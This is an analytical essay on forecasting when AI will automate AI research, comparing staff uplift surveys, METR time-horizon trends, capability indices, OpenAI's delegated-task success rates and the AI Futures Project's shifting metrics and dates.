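Anthropic's surveys are also the main evidence for the doubling time. Reported uplift rose from 1.25x to 4x in seven months, so uplift minus one grew from 0.25 to 3. That is 3.6 doublings, or one every two months. Mythos Preview was well above Anthropic's long-term capability trend, so Lifland and colleagues estimated when a model that good would have appeared on the old trend, which lengthened the doubling time to 3.5 months. Kokotajlo used five months, partly out of deference to Lifland and Greenblatt, who thought growth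 was slower.

The group argues that exaggeration matters less for the doubling time than for the level, unless it has been getting worse. This is right if people exaggerate in proportion to the true gain. For example, if everyone reports three times the true gain, the true uplift rose from about 1.08x to 2x, and uplift minus one still grew twelvefold. But the error in METR's experiment was 40 percentage points, which is larger than the whole gain in Anthropic's earlier survey. With an error that large, the true gain at the start could have been zero or negative, which would leave the doubling time undefined.

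METR's survey of technical workers points to slower growth. Asked the same question about each date, the median respondent estimated a value uplift of 1.3x for March 2025 and 2x for March 2026, and predicted 2.5x for March 2027. The first two answers imply that the gain above 1x doubles about every seven months, which would lead to a 20x uplift in August 2028. The prediction implies a doubling time of over 20 months, which would delay 20x until mid-2033. Most respondents don't work at leading AI companies, and predicting one's own future productivity is difficult, so I wouldn't put much weight on the later date. Still, the people reporting a 2x uplift expect much slower growth than the model assumes.

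The next table applies the simple model to each estimate of present uplift, with the threshold at 20x.

| Uplift in August 2026 | Source | Doubling every 3.5 months | Doubling every 5 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.04x | METR's experiment, new developers | March 2029 | April 2030 |
| 1.2x | METR's experiment, returning developers | July 2028 | May 2029 |
| 1.7x | Greenblatt's private estimate | January 2028 | August 2028 |
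| 2x | Kokotajlo's median | November 2027 | May 2028 |
| 4x | Anthropic's staff survey | May 2027 | September 2027 |

The dates in the first two rows are almost certainly too late, because METR's data come from an experiment that began a year earlier, with weaker models. The other dates run from May 2027 to August 2028, a narrow range for AI forecasting given that the estimates of uplift minus one differ by more than a factor of four. When growth is exponential and fast, an error in the starting point changes the forecast date relatively little. The date depends much more on whether the growth continues, which surveys over a few months can't establish.

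### From faster staff to faster progress

AI research needs compute for experiments as well as labor, so making engineers twice as fast makes AI progress less than twice as fast. If doubling effective labor sped up research by 1.4x, staff would have to become about three times as productive to speed it up by 1.7x.

METR's assessment of Anthropic in November surprised Lifland and colleagues. They calculate that it implies a 1.7x acceleration of progress due to AI, which they consider much more significant than a 1.7x increase in employees' productivity. They had estimated mid-2028 for an AI that could replace human researchers by extrapolating self-reported labor uplift, but came to expect it sooner because of METR's assessment.

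Unlike asking staff, measuring the speed of progress directly captures the effect that matters and doesn't depend on anyone's memory. Anthropic has also set itself a threshold for this measure. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains that, under the company's safety policy, the threshold is met if progress is twice as fast as its best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI's own research work could plausibly be the cause. Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra reads the METR report as showing that it already has.

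It is hard to tell how much of the acceleration AI caused. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain it, and tentatively attributed about 80% to AI. But METR's estimate of the acceleration itself ranged from 1.1x to 2.9x depending on how it analyzed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4x when it included other companies' models. Much of the evidence also came from tasks with clear answers, so a forecaster who measures uplift this way is still relying on test results.

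## The case against trusting any capability curve

Most of the forecasts described so far rely on test scores. The same scores can show steady, accelerating or slowing progress, depending on what the analyst puts on the vertical axis.

If an AI's score on Epoch AI's index, the ECI, rises by 14 points every year, its progress on that index is a straight line. Five points correspond to roughly one doubling of METR's time horizon, so the AI's time horizon grows about sevenfold a year, which looks explosive on a chart marked in hours. Meanwhile, its success rate on one-hour tasks flattens out as it nears 100%.

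None of these axes has a natural unit of ability. Nobody has shown that going from 130 to 135 on the ECI is as big an improvement as going from 160 to 165. The ECI's spacing comes from the logistic curve it assumes for every benchmark. An hour is a real unit, but it measures human time. In hours, the step from GPT-5 (2.3 hours) to Claude Opus 4.6 (about 12) was four times as large as all previous AI progress, which few people would accept as accurate.

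### Why a gap can close on one axis and widen on another

*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a forecast can depend on which quantity is extrapolated. The paper examines whether developers with a small fixed budget will catch up with leading companies that raise their spending exponentially. Both groups benefit from better chips and algorithms, so effective compute grows exponentially for both, but faster for the leaders.

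They took METR's trend and imagined a cheaper model that follows it more slowly from GPT-4 onwards. Then they plotted both models' time horizons and their success rates on tasks of four minutes, one hour and four hours. The table shows the same effect with simpler numbers. Both models start with a four-minute horizon, which doubles every six months for the leading model and every year for the cheaper one. Success falls with task length as in the earlier example of METR's formula.

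| Year | Leading model's horizon | Cheaper model's horizon | Leading model's success on one-hour tasks | Cheaper model's success on one-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 minutes | 4 minutes | 9% | 9% |
| 2 | 64 minutes | 16 minutes | 51% | 24% |
| 4 | 17 hours | 64 minutes | 92% | 51% |
| 6 | 273 hours | 4.3 hours | 99% | 78% |
| 8 | 4,369 hours | 17 hours | 99.9% | 92% |

The gap in horizons keeps growing, but the gap in success rates peaks at about 43 percentage points between years 3 and 4 and falls to 8 points by year 8. On four-hour tasks, the gap in success rates would peak about a year later, at 56 points.

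Suppose the leader's effective compute after t years is C₀ × b^t and the cheaper developer's is C₀ × a^t, where b is larger than a and both are above 1. If the metric has a ceiling, both models approach it and the gap must shrink to zero. For metrics without a ceiling, the gap depends on how the metric grows with compute C:

| Metric grows like | Gap after t years |
|---|---|
| C^k (a power of compute) | grows exponentially |
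| log C | t × (log b − log a), which grows steadily |
| log(log C) | approaches log(log b / log a), a constant |

Fogelson and colleagues prove that, for metrics with no ceiling and reasonably regular growth, the gap closes only if the metric grows more slowly than log(log C), which is extremely slow. The time horizon grows roughly as a power of compute, and a capability index grows roughly as the logarithm of compute. Both grow faster than log(log C), so neither gap closes.

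Both descriptions of the two models are correct, and which one matters depends on what people need. Any cheap phone can now beat the world chess champion. The best chess programs may keep improving for a long time, but someone who only wants to beat humans gains nothing from a stronger one.

The lack of a natural unit matters less when a forecaster only wants a date. A straight line on the ECI and an exponential in hours reach a threshold on the same day if the forecaster converts the threshold along with the data. The forecaster still assumes that the trend is straight on some particular scale, but can test that assumption against past data.

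Claims that progress has sped up or slowed down depend more on how the index is scaled. METR's estimate of a 1.9-fold acceleration for Anthropic, for example, compares slopes at different heights on an index. The comparison is fair only if a point near the top represents as much progress as a point lower down.

If the scale were simply stretched above a certain score, every company's models would seem to speed up on reaching that score. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist pointed out this autumn, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024), that they didn't. OpenAI's models sped up on the ECI in 2024. Anthropic's sped up only in late 2025, after passing the scores at which OpenAI's had sped up. A stretched scale can't easily explain both, but this is only a partial test, because the data are sparse and newer tests may simply reward the kind of reasoning that OpenAI trained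 for first. nostalgebraist suspects that Anthropic's models got the same gain from reinforcement learning as OpenAI's, a year later.

### Abilities that seem to appear suddenly

Researchers had an earlier version of this argument over "emergent" abilities, which seemed absent in small language models and then appeared abruptly in larger ones. In 2023 Schaeffer and colleagues argued that many of these jumps came from the way researchers scored the answers. If an answer requires ten correct tokens in a row and a model gets each one right with probability p, it gets the whole answer right with probability p^10. As p rises through 50%, 70%, 90% and 99%, the score goes from 0.1% to 3%, 35% and 90%. Someone who sees only the score would think the ability had appeared suddenly.

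Later work made such jumps look more regular. Fogelson and colleagues recount that Owen (2024) fitted S-curves to benchmark scores as a function of compute, and that Ruan and colleagues (2024) found that, after a log-odds conversion, the main factor behind many benchmarks rises with the logarithm of compute.

A smooth underlying quantity helps a forecaster only if they can measure it while the score is still near zero and know how many steps the task takes. The jump in the score also reflects a real change for users. A code-writing model whose programs compile 3% of the time is useless to most people, even if its per-token accuracy has improved steadily.

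The same reasoning gives a simple explanation of the time horizon. If an AI makes a mistake at each step with probability ε, the number of steps it can complete with overall success probability q is:

n ≈ −ln(q) / ε

An AI that is 99% accurate per step has a 50% chance of completing about 69 steps without an error. Raising its accuracy to 99.5% halves the error rate and doubles that horizon to about 138 steps. Errors fall by a constant factor each time compute grows by a constant factor, so exponential growth in compute produces exponential growth in the horizon.

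This explains the shape of METR's trend better than its pace. Fogelson and colleagues calculate from a standard scaling law that halving the error takes about 90 times the training compute, but Whitfill and colleagues' estimate implies that doubling the horizon takes less than five times. Either the steps aren't independent, for example because AIs notice and fix their own mistakes, or newer training methods reduce errors with far less compute.

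### Reasoning from the difficulty of the task

A score stuck near zero gives a forecaster almost nothing to extrapolate. Erdil (2025), then a researcher at Epoch AI, built a broader case on this problem in *What AI can currently do is not the story*. He accepted that extrapolation is often more reliable for tasks that AI can already do at some basic level. For tasks that AI can't yet do, he argued, forecasters should start from the task's difficulty and the resources needed to learn it.

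His historical examples reflect badly on extrapolators. In 2012 the economist Robin Hanson asked AI experts how much of the distance to human level the field had covered in the previous 20 years, and extrapolated from their answers that human-level AI was a century or more away. In 2013 Frey and Osborne assumed that computers could do only what programmers could spell out in rules. The AI researcher Andrew Ng's 2016 table of what AI could do didn't mention programming, mathematics, image generation or answering questions.

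Erdil makes the same complaint about a 2024 estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu. Acemoglu multiplies the share of work exposed to language models (20%) by the share of that work worth automating (23%) and by the productivity gain on those tasks (about 18%). The result is 0.8%, close to his published figure of 0.7% for the rise in economic output over ten years. Erdil thinks the arithmetic is reasonable for "LLMs, but better", but objects that Acemoglu, by using 20%, treats the range of tasks AI can do as nearly fixed for a decade.

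His alternative started from the human brain, which proves that certain resources are enough. He put them at 10^15 FLOP per second to run, 10^24 FLOP to train, a human lifetime of data, and a learning algorithm small enough to fit in the genome. For most tasks, developers had all of these by 2025 except the algorithm. Evolution found one using at most 10^45 FLOP, and Erdil estimated that the field had used between 10^26 and 10^30 in total. He then assumed that the amount needed was equally likely to fall in any factor of ten between what developers had already used and evolution's limit. There are 15 factors of ten between 10^30 and that limit. He expected developers to cover three of them by 2030, which gives a 20% chance of success, and he halved it to 10% in case the model was wrong.

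That figure is less grounded than it looks. The limit based on evolution is very loose, and if 10^36 FLOP were certain to be enough, the 20% would become 50%. Erdil also said the true probability should be significantly above 10%, because developers can make up for a worse algorithm with more compute, but he couldn't say how far above. The method has the same weakness as Cotra's biological anchors.

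It does better at predicting which tasks AI will master first. Erdil expected AI to reach human level earliest where it has plenty of data and where evolution hasn't given people especially good algorithms. He therefore expected scientific reasoning to come before perception and movement, whereas an influential 2023 study had treated scientific skill as a reason to expect a job to resist language models. Progress in mathematics has since supported his prediction. In October 2026 OpenAI released a collection of new mathematical results from an internal model, many with formal proofs. Extrapolators could also claim some credit, since AI's mathematics scores were already climbing steeply when Erdil wrote.

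The useful part of Erdil's argument is the distinction between tasks where capability curves work reasonably well and tasks where they don't. Long software tasks are now in the first group. Choosing research directions and designing useful tests, where METR's results are weakest, are closer to the second. For these, Erdil's approach would be to estimate how much feedback developers can collect and at what cost, though this doesn't give a date.

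### What happens when researchers delegate real work

Erdil worried that curves make forecasters expect too little of AI. Data from inside AI companies have led others to worry instead that curves fitted to test results overstate what AI can do at work.

OpenAI began publishing such data in September 2026. An AI classifier looks at the tasks that OpenAI's researchers give to coding agents, estimates how long each would take a person, and judges whether the agent succeeded. The analysis leaves out tasks whose outcome was unclear. OpenAI's November figures, reported in EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), use an updated method and count only successes without human intervention.

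| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed what they delegate, so the increase can't be attributed to better models alone. The effect could be large. From August to mid-October, agents succeeded at 79% of tasks monitoring training runs but only 25% of tasks writing code to run and serve models. If a team delegated only serving code at first and then switched two-fifths of its requests to monitoring, its average success rate would rise from 25% to 47% even if the agents hadn't improved. In its September report, OpenAI did single out monitoring as an area of notable growth.

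Changes in what people delegate could also have hidden progress. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, in *The Shift to Agentic AI*, found that the share of individual users of OpenAI's Codex who requested at least one task of more than eight hours rose almost tenfold in early 2026. These users were outside customers, but if OpenAI's researchers also began delegating more ambitious tasks, the tasks in each time band may have become harder.

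### How Naam gets a ratio of 33

Naam calculated ratios of 33 for OpenAI and 41 for Google by dividing a model's 80% horizon inferred from the ECI by the same model's 80% horizon on real tasks inside the company. When he instead used the best model available anywhere on September 1 for the numerator, with an inferred horizon of 26.7 hours, the ratios were 133 and 177.

The larger ratios imply internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. If the smaller ratios use the same internal figures, the matched models had inferred horizons of a little over six hours. So about a factor of four in the larger ratios comes from using a different model.

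The ratio of 33 changes little if the time horizon comes from METR's direct estimate instead of indirectly from the ECI. METR's November estimate for the newest models was about 40 hours at 50% success. If the 80% horizon is a fifth of that, as in the earlier worked example, it is eight hours, or 40 times OpenAI's internal figure. The direct estimate does cast doubt on the figure of 26.7 hours, and therefore on the ratio of 133.

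A better reply is that some delegated tasks may be impossible. Researchers try ideas that don't work, and they ask for a fix in one place when the problem is in another. But most of METR's tasks have been completed by at least one person. If more than a fifth of a company's tasks at every length are impossible, no AI can reach 80% success on them, and its 80% horizon will be zero however good it gets.

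OpenAI's published figures allow a rough calculation of how much this matters. The calculation places the two time bands at their midpoints on a logarithmic scale (2.8 and 5.7 hours) and draws METR's logistic curve through them. If no tasks are impossible, the 80% horizon in October is 16 minutes, close to the 12 implied by Naam's ratio. The other rows assume that a fixed share of the tasks is impossible and give the horizon on the rest.

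| Share of tasks that are impossible | 80% horizon in March | 80% horizon in October | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |
| 15% | 17 minutes | 34 minutes | 7 months |
| 30% | 25 minutes | 78 minutes | 4 months |

If 30% of the tasks were impossible, the real-world horizon would be almost five times as long, and Naam's ratio would fall from 33 to about 7. The change in the doubling time is more important. In the first row the gap is widening, as Naam says, but in the last row the real-world horizon grows nearly as fast as METR's, which doubles every 3.6 months.

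The 50% horizon is less sensitive to impossible tasks. Even assuming no tasks were impossible, it rose from about 50 minutes to 2.2 hours, doubling every five months. All these figures come from two time bands, and changes in delegation could have distorted them. Still, they suggest that the evidence for a widening gap depends heavily on using the 80% horizon.

Nobody has published what share of the tasks are impossible. It can't exceed 21% for monitoring, where agents succeeded 79% of the time, but it could be much higher for other work. Having human researchers try a sample of the failed tasks would help to estimate the share.

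Part of the remaining gap may arise because the two sides base task lengths on people with different knowledge of the code. METR found that its own engineers were about ten times faster than its contractors on tasks from METR's own code. If OpenAI's estimates assume a researcher who already knows the code, a three-hour task there might be a 30-hour task on METR's scale. That would explain much of the ratio even if both measurements were correct.

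Naam's critics also suggest that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports Anthropic's estimate that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. But "leading" means doing most of a task under human supervision, and the estimate relies partly on Claude's own ratings. For both reasons, it isn't comparable with OpenAI's success rates.

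The size of the gap makes this reply hard to believe. A factor of 33 is five doublings, or about 25 points on the ECI, and in late October the two companies' best public models were tied. Anthropic could still be getting more out of similar models, but it hasn't published success rates by task length, and Naam rightly criticizes it for this.

If the gap stays constant, correcting for its five doublings delays a forecast by 18 months at METR's current pace.

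### From finished tasks to faster research

Even if AI completed every task delegated to it, that would not show how much faster research was going. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) finds no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development, although AI is automating some parts of it. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan expects this pattern to last. He argues that people can give AI any work they understand well enough to specify as a task, but will keep the work between tasks, which is essential and hard to formalize. He cites software companies where AI now writes nearly all the code, but which still need engineers and ship products only moderately faster.

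Low success rates can also make agents look less useful than they are. In its September report, OpenAI found that over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention. Including those tasks would more than double a success rate that counts only unassisted work, and a short correction may take a researcher only minutes.

OpenAI also asked 101 people what they would give up to keep frontier agents for three months. According to The Rundown AI, the median answer was 40% of their team's headcount. Taken literally, this means a team with agents does as much as a team 1.7 times its size without them. The question was hypothetical, and people have overestimated how much AI helps them before. Still, the researchers gave this answer about agents that, without help, fail at more than half of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours.

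## What happens when forecasters change metric

Forecasters often replace a metric when a test saturates, companies stop publishing figures, or the quantity turns out to have little to do with the outcome. But changing the metric can also move a forecast date when nothing about AI has changed, and a forecaster can do it to rescue a forecast that was about to fail.

Readers comparing an old forecast with a new one should check what changed. If a tester releases a new version of the same test, the unit stays the same, but the new scale may stretch or compress the differences between models. If a forecaster keeps the same target but changes the metric, for example by using coding uplift instead of time horizon to predict when Automated Coder will arrive, they also have to choose a new threshold. If the target changes, for example from an AI that replaces programmers to one that replaces researchers,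 the old and new dates refer to different events and can't be compared directly. Forecasters often make several of these changes at once, which makes it hard to tell how much of the change in the forecast date came from new evidence.

### The many versions of Moore's law

*The Lives and Death of Moore's Law* (Tuomi, 2002) found that Moore's law has been a series of different claims, although people usually quote it as a single prediction that held for decades.

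| Period | What doubles | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 1965 | Components on the chip with the lowest cost per component | 12 months |
| 1975 | Components on the most complex chips | 24 months |
| 1980s | Transistors on a chip | 18 months |
| Early 1990s | Processing power of a chip | 18 months |
| Later 1990s | Computing power at a fixed cost | 18 months |

Gordon Moore, who co-founded Intel, made the first two claims himself. When he slowed the rate in 1975, he also switched from the chips with the lowest cost per component to the most complex chips, without announcing the change of metric. The 18-month figure came from other people, and Moore said he never gave it. The later versions also rest on more assumptions than the early ones, because a chip's processing power depends on how engineers use its transistors, and the price of computing also depends on competition.

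Intel's own processors fitted the popular version of Moore's law, with its 18-month doublings, badly. Tuomi found that their transistor counts doubled about every 22 months in the first decade, every 33 months after the 80386 chip of the 1980s, and every 54 months across the early Pentium families. Extrapolating from the 2,250 transistors of Intel's first microprocessor in 1971 gives almost 1.5 billion by 2000 with 18-month doublings, and about 52 million with Moore's two-year doublings. The Pentium 4, released that year, had 42 million.

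People also changed what they counted. In 1998 Intel released a version of its Celeron processor with extra memory on the same chip, and the transistor count rose from 7.5 million to 19 million within months. The increase came entirely from memory and amounted to 1.3 doublings, or more than two and a half years of progress at one doubling every two years.

Mollick (2006) argues that Moore's law seemed accurate because people kept revising it. But he gives Moore credit for the 1975 revision, which Moore stated as a forecast before growth had slowed. Moore expected the slowdown by 1980. He reasoned that engineers had already made most of the possible gains from cleverer layouts, and that a new type of memory chip, due by the end of the decade, would use up the rest. That type of chip failed commercially, so growth slowed at once, but the two-year doubling time he forecast still turned out to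 be right.

Tuomi is more critical of the evidence Moore presented in 1975. In 1965, Moore had predicted 65,000 components per chip by 1975. To support the prediction, he used a memory chip that held 16,384 bits but did his calculations as if it had 64,000 components. Tuomi therefore calls the prediction wrong, while Mollick calls it quite accurate. When a metric is this loosely defined, historians can disagree about whether a forecast came true even decades later.

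### Four forecasts in eleven months

The AI Futures Project changed its metrics several times between December 2025 and November 2026. It makes a good case study because it publishes its reasons along with its dates.

| Forecast | Main metrics | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Time horizon | Automated Coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Time horizon, new suite | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
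| August 2026 | Time horizon, uplift and revenue | Automated Coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | METR's estimate of acceleration, several extrapolations | Superhuman AI Researcher | Likely 2027 | Likely 2027 |

Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, gave four main reasons for the April change. They had switched to METR's Time Horizon 1.1, added three newly tested models, and shortened their estimates of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 for Kokotajlo and 4.5 for Lifland. Kokotajlo had also lowered the 80% time horizon required for Automated Coder from three years of work to one, because he found Claude Opus 4.6 so impressive.

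The effect of the lower threshold is the easiest of these to isolate. Cutting the threshold to a third removes log2(3), or about 1.6, doublings. At one doubling every four months, this makes the forecast date just over six months earlier, and it would have done so even if no AI had improved since December.

The faster doubling probably mattered more than the lower threshold. Suppose the best AI had an 80% horizon of one hour. On a simple exponential, reaching three work years (6,000 hours) takes 12.6 doublings, or 69 months at the old rate and 50 at Kokotajlo's new one. Lowering the threshold to one work year then shortens this to 44 months. The group's full model allows for superexponential growth, so its dates are earlier than these, but the comparison still gives a rough idea of how much each change mattered. Lifland's median also moved about as far as Kokotajlo's, although the update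 contains no mention of a change to Lifland's threshold.

Opus 4.6 affected Kokotajlo's forecast twice. Its measured time horizon supported a faster trend, and its impressiveness led him to lower the horizon he thought AI would need to replace engineers. This isn't necessarily double counting, because a model that is more useful than its time horizon suggests may be able to replace engineers at a shorter horizon. But the lower threshold rests on an impression, which readers can't check against data as they can a doubling time.

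In August, Lifland and colleagues kept the target and added two metrics, coding uplift and revenue. They did so because the time horizon's threshold is uncertain and because people disagree so strongly about whether the time horizon trend is superexponential that their predictions differ widely. Both problems matter less for uplift.

The medians moved only about half a year, and the three methods gave similar dates, which the group found surprising and somewhat encouraging. I would give this agreement limited weight. The group uses each metric to estimate how much effective compute Automated Coder requires, and then the same model converts that estimate into a date. The same three people also chose the inputs. If the model overestimates how fast effective compute grows, all three dates will be too early.

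The August update also clarified that the forecasts assume companies develop AI as fast as is technically feasible. This assumption affects the target too, because a late arrival won't count against the forecast if companies or governments deliberately slow development.

Half a year is also small compared with the uncertainty the forecasters report. In August, Lifland's 80% interval for Automated Coder ran from June 2027 to October 2070, and Kokotajlo's ran from January 2027 to April 2030.

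### METR's estimate of acceleration

The November forecast relied most on METR's assessment of Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how METR carried it out. A METR team equivalent to about 2.5 full-time staff spent eleven weeks at the company. The team held about 15 interviews and examined internal benchmark results and figures on staffing, training compute and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free AI use for the analysis.

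METR's headline figure, a roughly twofold speed-up since October 2025, applies only to well-specified tasks. The estimate from Anthropic's capability index is 1.9-fold, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, but it falls to 1.4-fold when METR includes other developers' models. To explain the gap, METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier figures may be too low, which could exaggerate its acceleration, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do.

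METR's figure is a different kind of metric from the ones the group had used before. It describes how much faster AI capability is growing than it used to, whereas a time horizon describes how capable AI is. Estimating it means comparing two slopes, and the later one covers only about a year. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) redrew the chart and found that a one-off jump with Anthropic's Mythos models, followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one, also matched the points quite well. This matters because a steeper slope keeps bringing a forecast forward, whereas a jump does so only once.

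Outsiders can't settle the question with the published data. METR could state its main conclusions, but it reports that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic said it was withholding information that could help other AI developers move faster.

The estimate also lost a qualification when it reached the public, much as Moore's law did. METR's claim was about well-specified tasks, but Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) introduces the finding as Anthropic developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year ago.

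### From acceleration to a date

Lifland and colleagues based their figure of a 1.7x speed-up due to AI on METR's estimate of the total speed-up and its guess that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. One simple way to get close to that figure is to raise the total speed-up of 2x to the power of 0.8, which gives about 1.74x. The same calculation gives 1.3x if the total is 1.4x, the figure that includes other developers. For totals between 1.3x and 3x, the range METR said would not surprise it, the result is between 1.2x and 2.4x.

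Even with Kokotajlo's inputs, the most aggressive of the three, the group's own model gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up of 1.7x or more by November. The authors therefore added several simpler methods and changed the milestone to Superhuman AI Researcher. They define this as roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than have the world's best human researchers without AI.

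| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| August model, keeping only runs that match the 1.7x estimate | February 2027 |
| Linear trend in "research taste", or skill at choosing what to investigate | July or September 2027 |
| Trend in how much AI speeds up software research per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Trend in how much of Anthropic's research is automated | Late 2027 |
| Trend in self-reported labor uplift | Mid-2028 |

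A simple model by Tom Davidson also gives 2027, but only by assuming that AI research can accelerate without more hardware.

The February date is the hardest to defend. It comes from the few simulations that reached 1.7x, an outcome that was very unlikely in the model. If the model was wrong about how automation works, those runs may match METR's estimate for the wrong reasons. The date also depends on which past values the runs must match. When the authors kept only runs in which AI was speeding up progress by 1.2x in May, the forecast moved later, because those runs showed slower growth than most of the others.

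The remaining methods don't depend on the old model being right, and they mostly give dates in the second half of 2027. But several rely on data from Anthropic, including employees' estimates of their own productivity and the company's figures on automation. If Anthropic is unusual, or overestimates how much AI helps it, several of these dates will be too early.

The change of milestone makes the revision in the last row of the table of medians look smaller than it was. In August, Kokotajlo had given a 50% chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029, so his forecast moved by about a year or somewhat more. Lifland's median for Automated Coder was January 2030, and a company would be unlikely to automate all its research before its coding, so Lifland's forecast for the new milestone must have moved by at least two years.

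The new metric also reversed the group's comparison with its *AI 2027* scenario. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) had put progress on quantitative metrics at roughly 65% of the scenario's pace, and in August the group put it at 70–90%. In November, the group calculated that the acceleration caused by AI was five months ahead of the scenario. These can all be right, because overall progress can lag behind a scenario while one part of it runs ahead, but a reader would get a very different impression depending on which comparison they saw.

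Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thinks the move towards earlier dates was correct but some people overdid it. He puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He also suspects that many forecasters were updating late, since Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing fast internal progress for months. If so, part of the November jump reflects evidence that was already available, and it would be a mistake to attribute the full two-year shift to one report.

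However, according to Lorica, METR reported finding no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, and a forecaster could reasonably act on that finding.

### Skeptics change metric too

People who expect slower progress have often switched from test scores to measures of real work, usually for the good reason that tests leave out much of what a job involves. But a measure of work can also be a poor basis for forecasting dates.

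MIT FutureTech's *New MIT research overturns prior view* (2026) contrasts Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's prediction that AI could surpass almost all humans at almost everything shortly after 2027 with findings that AI still fails at over 95% of remote freelance projects. A success rate of under 5% shows that AI can't yet replace freelancers, but not that replacement is many years away. Steady improvement can raise a score from 5% to 50% in three years, as in the earlier example of a very hard test. MIT FutureTech also raises this possibility, citing work from METR on abilities where AI goes from almost never succeeding to almost always succeeding within a few years.

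Measures of work also go out of date, so forecasters who switch from self-reports to experiments have to keep up with newer results. In *wunan's Shortform*, commenters discussed a company's report that its tests of AI research ability were close to saturation and that heavy users' median estimate of their own uplift was 2x. One reply dismissed the estimate, citing METR's finding that developers overestimate how much AI helps them. That finding is a good reason to doubt self-reports, but the experiment behind it is weak evidence that AI still slows developers down, because it used AI from early 2025 and METR's later data pointed to a speed-up.

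Doubts about surveys don't always favor slower forecasts either. In May, METR (2026) reviewed a risk report in which Anthropic used a survey of its staff. METR concluded that the survey provided little evidence about overall risk because of its size, its framing and the difficulty of getting accurate answers to such questions. It also objected that Anthropic's argument overlooked the possibility that AI could substantially speed up research well before fully automating it.

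Economic figures can mislead in the other direction. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, reports that the combined revenue of frontier companies grew 3.2x in 2024, 4.7x in 2025 and at an annualized 8x in early 2026. Todd also notes that OpenAI had been growing 3–4x a year and Anthropic 10x. As Anthropic became a larger share of the total, the combined growth rate would have risen even if neither company's growth had sped up.

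A forecaster who switches from one company's revenue to the industry's could report an acceleration that comes entirely from adding the companies together. Suppose one company has revenue of 10 and grows 3.5x a year, while another has revenue of 1 and grows 10x a year. Their combined revenue grows 4.1x in the first year, 4.9x in the second and 6.4x in the third, although neither company's growth rate changes.

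Skeptics can avoid choosing a metric after the fact by saying in advance which result would change their forecast. Redwood Research's April post *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* does this in its title, which continues with a promise to "radically shorten my timelines". The post defines 4x to mean that Anthropic would be just as happy if its technical staff had no AI but could do four hours of work in every hour. The author thought a gain that large was very unlikely.

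METR's later estimate, an AI-driven speed-up of 1.7x, falls a little short of that condition. If doubling effective labor speeds up research by 1.4x, as in the earlier example, then 4x labor speeds it up by about 2x, and a 1.7x speed-up corresponds to labor that is about three times as productive. The conversion is rough, but readers can see how close the evidence has come to the condition because the author named a number in advance.

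### Too few systems in common

To translate one metric into another, forecasters need systems measured on both, and few exist. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) began as a forecast of AI milestones but became an audit of the public data on 62 systems, with a cutoff of August 12, 2026. The breakdown below follows from its counts.

| Public data on the system | Open-weight systems | Closed systems |
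|---|---|---|
| Training compute only | 35 | 1 |
| METR time horizon only | 0 | 19 |
| Both | 0 | 7 |

A forecaster who wants to know how the time horizon depends on training compute has seven systems to work with. None of the closed systems from 2026 has a compute estimate, so the seven don't include the newest models. Costa also warns against treating the missing figures as random, because whether the public learns a model's compute depends on who built it and when.

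Measuring the time horizons of the 35 open-weight models would help, since they all have compute estimates already. Measuring ten of them would more than double the number of models with both figures. These measurements would not fully replace data on closed models, which may gain more or less capability than open-weight models from the same amount of compute.

The audit also found that 52 of its 71 substantive quantitative results (73%) came from one source, METR's Time Horizon 1.1 program. The record drew on 16 sources, but by a standard measure of concentration it was equivalent to fewer than two equally used ones. The 52 results may contain even less separate information than this measure suggests. Costa's record has 50% and 80% horizons for 26 systems, which would account for all 52, and METR calculates both of a system's horizons from the same fitted curve.

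Nobody else runs a long-term program comparable to METR's, so there is no independent record that could reveal a bias in its tasks or human times. Costa doesn't present this as a criticism of METR, whose careful documentation made the audit possible.

These percentages describe Costa's sample, not AI evaluation as a whole. Costa selected the systems partly to compare compute with capability, which favored those with METR results. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, for example, drew on a much wider range of tests. Companies may also have much fuller private data. But the audit describes the position of an outsider who wants to forecast time horizons from compute.

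### Linking an old test to a new one

A new version of the same test poses a similar problem. Linking means putting scores from the old and new versions on a common scale by using models measured on both. For METR's two suites, Costa fitted a straight line to the logarithms of the horizons:

log2(new horizon) = a + b × log2(old horizon)

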